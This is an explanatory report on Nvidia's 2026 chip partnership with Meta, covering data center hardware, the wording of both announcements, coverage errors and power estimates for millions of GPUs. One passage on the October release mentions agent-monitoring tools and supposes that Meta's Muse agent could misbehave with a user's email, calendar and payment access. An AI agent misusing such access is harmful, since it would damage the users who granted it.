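# Nvidia's February 2026 deal to supply Meta with millions of AI chips

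## What do GPUs, CPUs and network switches do in an AI data center?

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips and networks for artificial intelligence. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is among the top buyers of its AI chips, according to Reuters' *Meta to spend up to $65 billion this year* (2025). In February 2026, Meta announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia to equip its data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings where thousands of computers train AI models and answer requests. The equipment is mainly GPUs, CPUs and network switches.

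Nvidia designs its chips and hires contractors to make them, a business model known as "fabless". NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its products. This spares Nvidia the cost of factories, but its deliveries depend on other companies' capacity. To secure supply in periods of growth, Nvidia may pay deposits or place orders that it cannot cancel. The company first became known for graphics chips, bought the networking firm Mellanox in 2020 and released its first data center CPU, Grace, in 2023. It can now supply most of the electronics in an AI cluster, a large group of computers that work together on the same job.

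Meta first needed such hardware for video, well before chatbots. Facebook used to rank posts that a person's friends, typically a few hundred people, had interacted with, according to a history of Meta's infrastructure (Meta, 2025). When short videos became popular in the late 2010s, Meta had to choose for each viewer from everything that anyone had uploaded. Its engineers turned every video into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar videos close together, and built models that use a person's clicks to predict what they will want to watch next. Advertising depends on similar models. On an October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described the company as "three giant transformers" that run Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations (Meta, 2025). A transformer is a neural network design that most chatbots also use.

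The Muse models are a newer use. Meta presented the first of them in April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*). In September the company added a personal agent, also called Muse, which can draft and send an email or look for a good price on a purchase (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

### One request

A CPU, or central processing unit, is a general-purpose processor. It runs operating systems, databases and ordinary software, and it is good at work where the next instruction depends on the result of the last. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel. That suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Training uses data to set the adjustable numbers in those tables, called the model's parameters, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

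When someone types a question into Meta's AI app, the message first reaches a CPU server. Ordinary software there checks the account, gathers the earlier conversation, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to a group of GPUs. Inference then has two stages, which Meta (2025) described in a post on how it serves language models.

The first is prefill, in which the GPUs process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token in a "key-value cache" to avoid recomputing them. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic because the model relates the prompt's tokens to one another, and that work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Meta wants the first piece of the answer to appear within 350 milliseconds.

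In the next stage, decoding, the GPUs produce the answer one token at a time. They must fetch the parameters and the cache from memory again for each new token, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. The target is under 25 milliseconds per token, or more than 40 tokens a second. Because the two stages strain different parts of a chip, Meta has been moving toward running them on separate groups of machines, potentially with different hardware in each.

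One GPU is rarely enough for a large model. Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, but the Nvidia H100 GPUs that Meta trained it on have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Engineers therefore split each layer of a model across several GPUs, which compute partial results and add them together before the next layer can start. This addition can take as much as 30% of the total response time, so GPUs that share a model need very fast links. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects GPUs within a server or, in newer systems, across a whole rack.

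Each person's Muse agent has a dedicated secure computer with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. In practice this is a virtual machine, an isolated share of a server that works like a separate computer. A browser is ordinary CPU software, so presumably the GPUs run the model to work out what to do next, CPUs load the web page or send the email, and the result returns to the GPUs as new text.

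All of this has to be efficient because it happens so often. Meta's Llama models served nearly one billion people a month, according to *Optimizing Deployment Configurations for LLM Inference* (2026).

### One training step

Training puts far more GPUs on a single task. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s, in servers with eight GPUs and two CPUs each.

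In one configuration, the GPUs held 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs. Each training step began with about 16 million tokens of text, divided among the copies. The data came from 7,500 storage servers that could together sustain two terabytes a second. Each copy predicted the next token throughout its share of the text, compared its predictions with the real text and calculated gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The copies then combined their gradients over the network and made the same update, so they all began the next step with identical parameters.

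Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one step needs around 4 × 10^19 operations. Each GPU sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, so 16,384 of them working together would finish a step in roughly six seconds. Meta's budget for the whole run was 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is more than 900,000 such steps, or a little over two months of continuous training.

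Every few seconds, thousands of GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data. Network switches carry this traffic by receiving data on one cable and forwarding it on another, toward the GPU that needs it. In the Llama 3 cluster, a switch in each rack served 16 GPUs. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and a third joined eight pods. The links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to send data at once. Full capacity would have required more switches and cables, so Meta's engineers arranged the training job to work within that limit. GPUs that shared a layer of the model sat in the same server and communicated over NVLink. The longer routes were used to combine gradients, a step that can better tolerate delay.

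How much does a slow network cost? Meta (2026) gave a simple formula in a post about GEM, the model behind its ad recommendations, which trains on several thousand GPUs:

step time = the maximum, over all GPUs, of max(computing time, communication time)

The inner maximum is there because a GPU can compute and communicate at the same time. If computing takes longer, communication adds no time and a faster network doesn't help, but if communication takes longer, expensive GPUs sit idle. The outer maximum is there because all the GPUs must finish before the next step, so one slow chip or congested cable delays thousands of others.

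In practice, GPUs do much less arithmetic than they could in theory. The Llama 3 runs reached 38% to 43% of the theoretical maximum, and GEM reaches 20% to 25%, after Meta doubled GEM's figure in a year. The network causes some of the loss, but memory limits and uneven work also contribute.

Failures also disrupt training more than web serving. A single broken part can halt a training job, whereas if a web server breaks, another machine can retry the request. Meta attributed 148 interruptions of the Llama 3 training run to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory and 35 to network switches or cables. The system regularly saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, so that a restart would lose only the most recent work.

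### Racks, gigawatts and capital expenditure

A rack is a cabinet that holds servers. Data center operators traditionally filled racks with separate servers, but in a rack-scale system the GPUs, CPUs and switches in the cabinet form one machine, which Nvidia designs and sells as a unit. The Blackwell version connects 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. All 72 GPUs can exchange data over NVLink, compared with eight in each Llama 3 server, so a much larger model can run on GPUs that are all connected by these fast links.

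Two networks carry data beyond the rack. The "back-end" network carries traffic among GPUs, and the "front-end" network connects the machines to everything else, including the CPU servers that prepare data. At one Meta site with Blackwell systems, the back-end network provides 800 gigabits a second per GPU and the front-end network provides 200, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers.

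Nearly every large AI deal uses the gigawatt of compute, a unit that measures AI hardware by the power it draws. One gigawatt is a billion watts. Measuring by power makes sense because, according to Ardestani and colleagues in the same paper, electricity limits AI data centers more than the supply of chips does. Their site has 83,000 GPUs and a power supply of 150 megawatts, which also has to cover cooling, networks and storage. At that ratio, a gigawatt would support about 550,000 GPUs. The number changes with each generation of chips, so a promise in gigawatts doesn't specify an exact number of GPUs or a price.

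Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and network equipment. Companies report the cash as they spend it, but they spread the cost over the asset's useful life when they calculate profit, so a large order can reduce cash well before it fully reduces profit. In January 2025 Meta planned $60 billion to $65 billion of capital expenditure for the year, mostly on data centers and servers, up from between $35 billion and $40 billion in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics.

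### Arm and x86

CPUs differ in their instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Intel created the x86 instruction set in the 1970s, and Intel and AMD make nearly all the x86 chips in servers. Arm, a British company, licenses its instruction set to companies that design their own server CPUs, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose Grace CPU uses it. A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip, so its developers have to recompile and test it. This is easy for some software but slow for a company with decades of accumulated code. Arm chips have a reputation for using less power, probably more because of how particular chips are designed than because of the instruction set.

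### Meta's Nvidia hardware before 2026

Meta was a large Nvidia customer long before the partnership. In 2017 it designed a research cluster with 22,000 V100 GPUs. On January 24, 2022, Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) announced the successor, which had 6,080 A100s in 760 Nvidia systems on an Nvidia network. The standard version of those systems had AMD processors, according to Data Center Dynamics, so the CPUs were probably x86. The cluster later grew to 16,000 A100s, and Meta trained its first two generations of Llama models on it. In late 2023 Meta built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, one with Nvidia's InfiniBand network and the other with Ethernet, partly to compare the two. Meta (2024) set a goal in March 2024 of having 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, and in October it introduced Catalina, its own version of Nvidia's Blackwell rack. By September 2025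 it had emptied five working data centers to make room for a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. Zuckerberg's target for the end of 2025 was more than 1.3 million GPUs, not limited to Nvidia's. A firmer figure comes from Bland's *AI Infra at Meta* (2025), which in August 2025 put Meta's Nvidia GPUs alone at the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s.

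## What did Nvidia and Meta announce, and what did they commit to?

Nvidia and Meta announced the partnership in separate statements on February 17, 2026. Nvidia published a detailed press release, while Meta posted a few paragraphs on its own site and referred readers to Nvidia's newsroom for the rest, so most of the public information comes from the seller. Meta described a multi-year partnership and the "large-scale deployment of NVIDIA technology", but did not use the word "millions" or name Grace or Blackwell.

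Neither company has published a contract, so the exact wording of their statements matters more than usual. Both statements mix equipment Meta already uses with equipment it plans to install, and one also includes equipment it might install.

### The February promises

The strongest wording in the February statements is that Meta "has adopted" Spectrum-X and Confidential Computing. Spectrum-X is Nvidia's Ethernet platform for AI clusters, made of switches and matching network cards. NVIDIA (2025) had already announced that Meta would use Spectrum-X switches in its AI data centers. The February statements add that the adoption runs "across its infrastructure footprint", and Nvidia also wrote of integrating the switches with FBOSS (Facebook Open Switching System), the software Meta uses to run its switches. Neither company said what share of Meta's network runs on Spectrum-X. Confidential Computing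 is a hardware feature that shields data while a processor is working on it. Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp.

Nvidia wrote that the partnership will enable the large-scale deployment of its CPUs and of millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, without saying how many of each GPU generation. The word "enable" leaves Meta some room to take the chips later, or in smaller numbers, than a reader might assume. Nvidia was more direct about the current generation, saying that Meta will deploy systems built on the GB300, which contains Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

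Nvidia described its work with Meta on Grace CPUs as continuing, so the project is more than a plan. It called the result the first large-scale Grace-only deployment, meaning servers with Grace CPUs and no GPUs. These servers are for Meta's production applications, the ordinary software behind its services. Nvidia did not give a number for "large-scale".

The announcement's weakest wording is about Vera, Nvidia's next CPU. Nvidia wrote that the companies were working together on deploying it, with "the potential for large-scale deployment in 2027", which does not commit Meta to buying any Vera servers. In Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026), Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with the largest data center operators, said that Meta had already run some workloads on Vera and that the results looked "very promising". Vera CPUs also come inside Vera Rubin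 racks, so Meta will receive some whenever it takes those racks, and the uncertainty is about Vera CPUs in servers of their own.

Finally, engineering teams from both companies will work together to optimize AI models for Meta's main workloads. The companies promised to do this work but gave no measurable target, such as a percentage gain in speed.

A press release is not normally a contract. Any obligation for Meta to buy would come from a signed agreement or a purchase order, and neither is public. Nvidia's releases also carry a legal notice about "forward-looking statements", which are statements about what a company expects to happen. US law protects companies from some investor lawsuits over such statements if they come with adequate warnings. In its report for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) listed words that typically mark these statements, including both "will" and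 "potential". So for an investor who relied on the announcement, the legal difference between "Meta will deploy" and "potential for deployment" is smaller than the wording suggests. The choice of wording is still informative, since companies have reasons to use the stronger word when they can.

### What "sell" means

Reuters reported that Nvidia had "signed a multiyear deal to sell" the chips to Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for 'Millions' of Chips* (2026) used the phrase "agreed to deploy", which doesn't necessarily imply a sale, since a company can deploy chips it doesn't own.

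The partnership extends beyond Meta's own buildings. In its results for fiscal 2026, Nvidia described it as "spanning on-premises, cloud and AI infrastructure". On-premises equipment sits in Meta's data centers. In the cloud, another company buys the GPUs and Meta rents time on them. Those GPUs might also count toward the "millions", but Nvidia hasn't explained how it counts.

Nvidia may bill another company first, even for chips that go into Meta's own data centers. It distinguishes direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy its products through a direct customer. Direct customers include server manufacturers, system integrators and cloud companies. In the quarter that ended July 26, direct customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to several of the big server assemblers, accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue, though Nvidia cautions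 that the end customer may be elsewhere.

"Sell" is therefore best read as shorthand for Nvidia supplying the chips and Meta ultimately paying for them or for their use. Unlike Meta's statement, the Reuters report says there is a signed deal, but it doesn't specify what kind. Large buyers often sign a framework agreement that sets prices and terms, then become liable only as they place individual purchase orders. They may instead commit to a fixed quantity from the start.

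There is some evidence of actual orders. In the shareholder letter in its fiscal 2026 annual report, Nvidia wrote that it had received additional purchase orders since October 2025 and further diversified its customer base, naming Meta, Anthropic and several smaller AI companies (NVIDIA, 2026). It didn't make clear which orders came from which company. Nvidia also wrote that it expected Blackwell and Rubin to generate more than $1 trillion in revenue from all customers combined from the start of 2025 through 2027.

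### What the companies did not disclose

The announcements omit most of what a reader would look for in a supply contract:

- the price, whether per chip or in total
- the exact number of GPUs, CPUs or switches
- a delivery schedule
- an end date
- either side's right to cancel, and any penalty for doing so
- whether the deal limits Meta's purchases from other suppliers

This isn't unusual. US securities rules require listed companies to publish certain important contracts, but generally exempt ordinary supply contracts unless the business substantially depends on them. Companies must still report their total obligations, so their financial filings may show traces of the deal.

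On March 31, 2026, six weeks after the announcement, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report. About $42 billion of this was due in 2026 and $48 billion in 2027, leaving roughly $148 billion for later years. In April, Meta added about $24 billion in new infrastructure contracts. If Meta has placed firm orders with Nvidia, these figures should include them. But the total also covers rented cloud capacity, data centers, other servers and network equipment, and the headsets and smart glasses of Meta's Reality Labs division, and Meta doesn't break it down by supplier.

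In the same note, Meta disclosed that it had set aside $5 billion of money market funds because of restrictions in a "multi-year purchase agreement", and that it expects to get the money back once it has met its purchase obligations. At least one of Meta's suppliers therefore obtained a form of security for a long-term order. Meta didn't name the supplier, which could be Nvidia but could as easily be a maker of memory chips or some other company, so the $5 billion can't be treated as a term of the Nvidia deal.

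Nvidia's filings are no more specific. Companies must report when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, but they don't have to name it. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's two largest direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In the first half of fiscal 2027, three customers passed the threshold, with 16%, 15% and 13%. Any of them could be a manufacturer that builds servers for several technology companies.

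Outside estimates of Meta's share also differ. Bloomberg put it at about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Reuters reported that Meta was widely believed to be one of four customers that together made up 61% of revenue in a single quarter, an average of about 15% each. The two estimates may both be right if they cover different periods or treat indirect purchases differently. Still, a customer at 9% would fall just below the reporting threshold, so it wouldn't appear in Nvidia's list.

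The deal may also have contributed to a rise in the money customers owed Nvidia, from $38.5 billion in January 2026 to $63.1 billion in July. Nvidia attributed the increase to "extended payment terms on large multi-quarter agreements" with certain investment-grade customers, meaning companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Meta fits that description, but so do Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. The explanation does show that Nvidia was signing long agreements of roughly this kind in the first half of 2026 and letting some buyers pay later.

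On cancellation, Nvidia reports its own commitments in more detail than its customers'. Its commitments to suppliers totaled $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. They reached $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia presumably wouldn't commit to this much without some assurance from its customers, but it is unknown how much of that assurance is contractual. Nvidia also warns in its quarterly report that customers may postpone purchases of new chips if they lack data center space, power or capital.

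The deal's duration is also vague, since "multiyear" could mean two years or ten. "Multigenerational" is slightly more helpful because the February announcement covers Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia's roadmap continues to Rubin Ultra and then Feynman. Meta could extend the partnership to those chips, but Nvidia didn't promise it any of them in February.

Neither company described the deal as exclusive. Meta was already a major customer of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and was in talks with Google about using its AI chips.

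### Mistakes in the coverage

The announcement was vague, and several errors spread in the news coverage, the most consequential about the number of CPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and "a similar number of Grace central processing units". Nvidia's release gave no number for Grace CPUs, and it used "millions" for Blackwell and Rubin GPUs combined. Counting the CPUs inside GPU racks wouldn't support the claim either, because a Blackwell rack has only half as many Grace CPUs as GPUs, and Rubin racks use Vera CPUs instead of Grace.

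The same article said Meta would deploy Vera from 2027, but Nvidia described this only as a potential deployment. It also included InfiniBand in the deal. Meta has used InfiniBand before, but the February announcement covers Spectrum-X Ethernet. SiliconANGLE called Meta the first company to deploy standalone Grace CPUs, while Nvidia claimed only that this was the first such deployment at large scale.

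The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market* reported that Meta had "committed to purchasing" millions of chips, including standalone Grace and Vera CPUs. That may be true of the GPUs if the unpublished agreement contains a firm order, but for Vera the claim goes well beyond the public text.

Neither company has disclosed the deal's value, so any dollar figure for it is an outside estimate, and its source matters. De Boer wrote in *NVIDIA's Deal With Meta* that Meta was "betting $135 billion" on standalone Grace CPUs, but that figure was the top of Meta's range for all capital expenditure in 2026, including buildings and every other kind of chip. *Silicon Giants Unite* (2026) gave the size of Meta's bet as $50 billion in its headline.

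### The October release

On October 26, 2026, Nvidia and Meta announced that they would expand their collaboration on Muse, the AI models and personal agent that Meta had launched since February. The expansion is mainly meant to make training and inference for Muse faster and cheaper on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia will also invest $3 billion in Meta's share sale.

The table compares the wording for each item.

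| Item | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell GPUs | Part of the "millions"; Meta will deploy GB300 systems | Absent |
| Rubin GPUs | Part of the "millions" | Meta "intends to expand" deployment |
| Grace CPUs | Large-scale Grace-only deployment | Absent |
| Vera CPUs | "Potential for large-scale deployment in 2027" | Meta "intends to expand" deployment |
| Spectrum-X | Meta "has adopted" it | Meta "will also deploy" it |
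| BlueField-4 | Absent | Meta "will also deploy" it |
| Confidential Computing | Meta "has adopted" it for WhatsApp | Absent |
| Joint engineering | Models for Meta's core workloads | Muse models and agents |
| OpenShell and Sentry | Absent | The companies "will also consider" them |

Vera is the one February promise that clearly became firmer, going from a potential deployment to one that Meta intended by October. Meta's intention is still not an order, and the new wording omits the year 2027 and the phrase "large-scale". Meta intends to expand its deployment of "NVIDIA infrastructure, including Vera Rubin and Vera CPUs", which could mean that it already has Vera CPUs and wants more, or that it will add them to its other Nvidia equipment. Nvidia listed the CPUs separately from the Vera Rubin systems that contain them, which suggests standalone servers, though it didn't use the word "standalone".

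The language about Rubin is if anything softer than before, since "intends to expand" replaces "will enable". But in February nobody could take delivery of Rubin in volume. Production shipments began in the quarter that started in late July, so by October Meta was talking about hardware that existed. Rubin's availability seems like a better reason for confidence than any change in wording.

Meta was already using Spectrum-X, and the phrase "will also deploy" suggests further installations. The definite addition is BlueField-4, a data processing unit, a chip that takes over networking, storage and security tasks so that a server's main processors don't have to. Nvidia said its purpose at Meta was to improve network efficiency and throughput. Nvidia gave no quantities or dates for any of this hardware.

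Nvidia describes OpenShell as a tool for deploying AI agents safely and Sentry as one for monitoring their behavior. Meta might be interested because Muse can access a user's email, calendar, payments and health apps, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (2026), and an agent that misbehaves with that access could do real damage. But agreeing to "consider" the tools is not a promise to use them, so Meta could reject both without going back on the announcement.

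Some coverage of the October release was also misleading. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, described the chips in the headline as part of "a $3bn deal", which reads like a price, but Nvidia is paying Meta the $3 billion in exchange for shares. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta*, wrote in the headline that Muse "moves to Vera Rubin", as if the switch were under way, although a caption in the article correctly describes it as an intention. Nvidia's own summary has a milder version of the same problem, because a bullet point at the top reads "Meta to expand" its deployment and the word "intends" appears only in the body.

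Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of both announcements, resigned in November. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive, told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). A change of chief executive doesn't normally affect a company's contracts, so whatever Nvidia and Meta signed should still apply.

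Deliveries will be a better test of the deal than further announcements. On November 17, Nvidia confirmed that the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack had shipped. Secwatch.observer's summary of the results lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius as customers. Meta's absence from the list is weak evidence of a delay, because all five companies rent out computing power and Nvidia has a commercial reason to advertise where its new racks are available. Meta could also be using Rubin GPUs through a cloud company before it installs its own.

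## How many GPUs is "millions", and what does it take to run them?

"Millions" means at least two million GPUs, and neither company has given a more exact number. For comparison, Meta's Nvidia fleet was equivalent to more than 600,000 H100s in August 2025, although one Blackwell or Rubin GPU does the work of several H100s. The space and electricity that two million GPUs need depend mostly on the racks that hold them.

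### The GB300 and Vera Rubin racks

Nvidia sells both generations as a rack-scale system called the NVL72, named for its NVLink connections and 72 GPUs. The table uses Nvidia's own specifications for the GB300 and Vera Rubin versions. Bandwidth is how much data can move each second, and a petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second.

| Per rack | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
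| GPUs | 72 Blackwell Ultra | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 36 Grace | 36 Vera |
| GPU memory | 20 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| GPU memory bandwidth | Up to 576 terabytes a second | 1,400 terabytes a second |
| NVLink bandwidth | 130 terabytes a second | 216 terabytes a second |
| CPU memory | 17 terabytes | Up to 54 terabytes |
| Four-bit arithmetic (dense) | 1,080 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |

GPUs of both generations have 288 gigabytes of memory, but Rubin's memory is about 2.4 times as fast. This should help most with decoding, which depends on memory speed. The parameters of Llama 3 405B, which take up 810 gigabytes, would fit on three GPUs of either generation, instead of eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

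Older articles about Rubin overstate the bandwidth of the machine that Meta would receive. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* put memory bandwidth at 22 terabytes a second per GPU, but Nvidia now lists 19.2, which is 13% lower. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* put NVLink bandwidth at 260 terabytes a second per rack, and the figure is now 216, which is 17% lower.

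A rack like this produces a lot of heat. Each GB300 GPU can draw 1.4 kilowatts, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU*, so 72 of them can draw about 101 kilowatts. The CPUs, switches and other parts bring the usual estimate for the full rack to between 130 and 140 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes use on average. Fans can't remove that much heat from one cabinet, so the GB300 rack is fully liquid-cooled, according to NVIDIA. The server maker Supermicro (2026) sells a version with direct liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips.

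The Vera Rubin rack also relies entirely on liquid cooling. The liquid can enter at 45°C and still cool the chips, because they run hotter than that. In most climates, outdoor air can bring the returning liquid back down to 45°C, so the operator needs less refrigeration, which uses a lot of power.

Meta doesn't always use Nvidia's standard layout. Its Catalina system, based on the earlier GB200, splits the 72 GPUs across two racks of 36, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an account by Meta engineers. NVLink still joins all 72 into one group. Catalina also has one Grace CPU for every GPU, twice the usual ratio, and 800 gigabits a second of network capacity per GPU, which the engineers wanted before the rest of the industry did.

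### Nvidia's claims about Rubin

Nvidia's main performance claims compare Rubin with the GB200, not with the newer GB300. Meta will also use GB300 systems, so its gain from the GB300 to Rubin would be smaller than advertised.

NVIDIA projects that training on Rubin will take only a quarter as many GPUs. The projection assumes a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month.

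Most of that gain comes from faster arithmetic on numbers stored in only four bits. In Nvidia's four-bit format, a Rubin GPU can do 35 petaflops of training arithmetic, which is 3.5 times as much as a GPU in a GB200 system (10 petaflops) and 2.3 times as much as one in a GB300 (15 petaflops). With the 16-bit numbers Meta used to train Llama 3, a Rubin GPU is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200's. Meta's gain on Muse will therefore depend on how much of the training it can do in four bits without making the model worse.

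The fivefold improvement in inference arithmetic that Tom's Hardware reported is harder to accept. It compares 50 petaflops for Rubin, which Nvidia labels a "sparse" figure, with a "dense" figure of 10 for Blackwell. Sparse figures, unlike dense ones, are based on the chip skipping some multiplications by zero. Blackwell's sparse figure is 20 petaflops, so the like-for-like improvement is 2.5 times. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the blogger chuanli11 (2026) lists the whole range of speedups, from 1.6 to 5 times, as Nvidia's claims, separately from the specifications.

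Nvidia also claims that Rubin cuts the cost of inference to a tenth of the GB200's and produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. It based both figures on one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. Compared like for like, Rubin's memory is only 2.4 times as fast and its arithmetic at most 3.5 times as fast, so the rest of the gain must come from faster links, better software and the choice of test. Nvidia specifies "highly interactive" use, in which each person receives tokens very quickly. Older hardware tends to be inefficient at this, so Meta might save much less on requests that can wait.

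Nvidia reported leading inference results for the Vera Rubin rack in a preview round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). These results are stronger evidence than a projection, but they don't confirm the factor of ten for Meta's models.

### What counts as one GPU

A Blackwell or Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies. Chipmaking equipment can print a die only up to a certain size, so Nvidia puts two side by side in one package and links them closely enough for software to treat them as a single GPU. The two dies in a Rubin GPU together have 336 billion transistors.

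In March 2025, Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU, and Wccftech (2025) reported that the coming Rubin rack would be called the NVL144, although it would hold 72 packages. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia went back to calling it the NVL72, though the number of chips had not changed. This led Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on data center hardware, to write that the proper branding was now unclear.

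Nvidia has since reused the name NVL144 for a later rack, Kyber NVL144. Nvidia's 2025 plans listed that rack as having 576 GPUs, counting each of the four dies in its 144 packages as a GPU. The new name apparently reflects a switch to counting packages there too. In an article, an "NVL144" may therefore have 72 packages or 144, depending on when the article was written.

Nvidia announced the partnership with Meta a month after CES, and its current specifications count 72 GPUs per rack, so "millions" most likely refers to packages. But Nvidia didn't define the word in the announcement. If it was counting dies, two million GPUs would be one million packages, and Meta would need half as many racks and about half the power.

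Some of Meta's figures use another unit, the H100 equivalent, which expresses newer chips as the number of H100s that would do the same work. A count in H100 equivalents can be several times the number of physical GPUs.

### Racks and gigawatts

At 72 to a rack, two million GPUs fill about 27,800 racks. In Catalina's layout, the same number would need 55,600 cabinets.

Suppose all of them are GB300s, at 135 kilowatts a rack. Then the racks alone draw:

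27,800 × 135 kilowatts ≈ 3.75 gigawatts

The site also has to power its cooling, storage and main network switches, and it loses some electricity in conversion. If we assume all this adds 15%, the total is 4.3 gigawatts.

Two figures help check the answer. The Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues described has 1.8 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. Nvidia's planning figure for Rubin is 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

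| Basis | Power per GPU | Power for two million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 GPUs alone, at full power | 1.4 kilowatts | 2.8 gigawatts |
| Meta's existing Blackwell site | 1.8 kilowatts | 3.6 gigawatts |
| GB300 racks plus 15% | 2.2 kilowatts | 4.3 gigawatts |
| Nvidia's plan for a Rubin site | 2.5 kilowatts | 5.0 gigawatts |

Meta's ratio is lower than the GB300 estimate, probably because thousands of chips rarely reach their maximum power at once, which lets an operator install more of them. The Rubin figure assumes a large site that follows Nvidia's design, so Meta might need somewhat more power.

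Two million GPUs and their supporting equipment would therefore need roughly 3.6 to 5 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Running constantly at 4 gigawatts, they would use 35 terawatt-hours a year, a little under 1% of US electricity consumption. If "millions" means three or four million, the power requirement grows in proportion.

### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta is building two very large sites that could hold many of these GPUs. One of them, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio, where two years earlier Meta ran an ordinary data center for web traffic. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Prometheus would come online in 2026 and exceed one gigawatt, according to Converge Digest's *Meta’s Prometheus and Hyperion Superclusters Aim for Multi-Gigawatts* (2025).

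By October 19, 2026, Meta had finished the first phase and used it to train the Muse models. Lee and colleagues described hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, some of them temporary-style structures that were built quickly. In February, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) had mentioned only tens of thousands. Meta plans to reach about one million, but the engineers gave no date.

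One gigawatt doesn't seem to be enough for one million GPUs. It would leave one kilowatt for each, and a GB300 GPU can use more than that even without counting its cooling. At Meta's existing ratio, a million GPUs need 1.8 gigawatts, and if they were all Rubins they would need 2.5. It seems more likely that Prometheus will grow well beyond a gigawatt than that the million GPUs are dies. Half a million packages, with two dies each, would need between 0.9 and 1.25 gigawatts, but Lee and colleagues count 72 GPUs in an NVL72 system, so they are evidently counting packages.

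Some of the GPUs will also be idle at any given time. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), The Register reported, based on information from Meta, that more than 11% of the GPUs at Prometheus had failed or were waiting as spares. That would fit a setup where 64 of every 72 GPUs work and eight stay in reserve. The same share of two million GPUs would be about 220,000.

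The spares make sense because large training jobs stop often. Engineers training Muse Wonder, a recent Meta model, measured one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Later fixes raised the figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or about 32 minutes for a job of the same size. Meta still kept its "goodput", the share of the system's time spent on useful training, above 85% in the first stage of training and above 90% in the later reinforcement learning.

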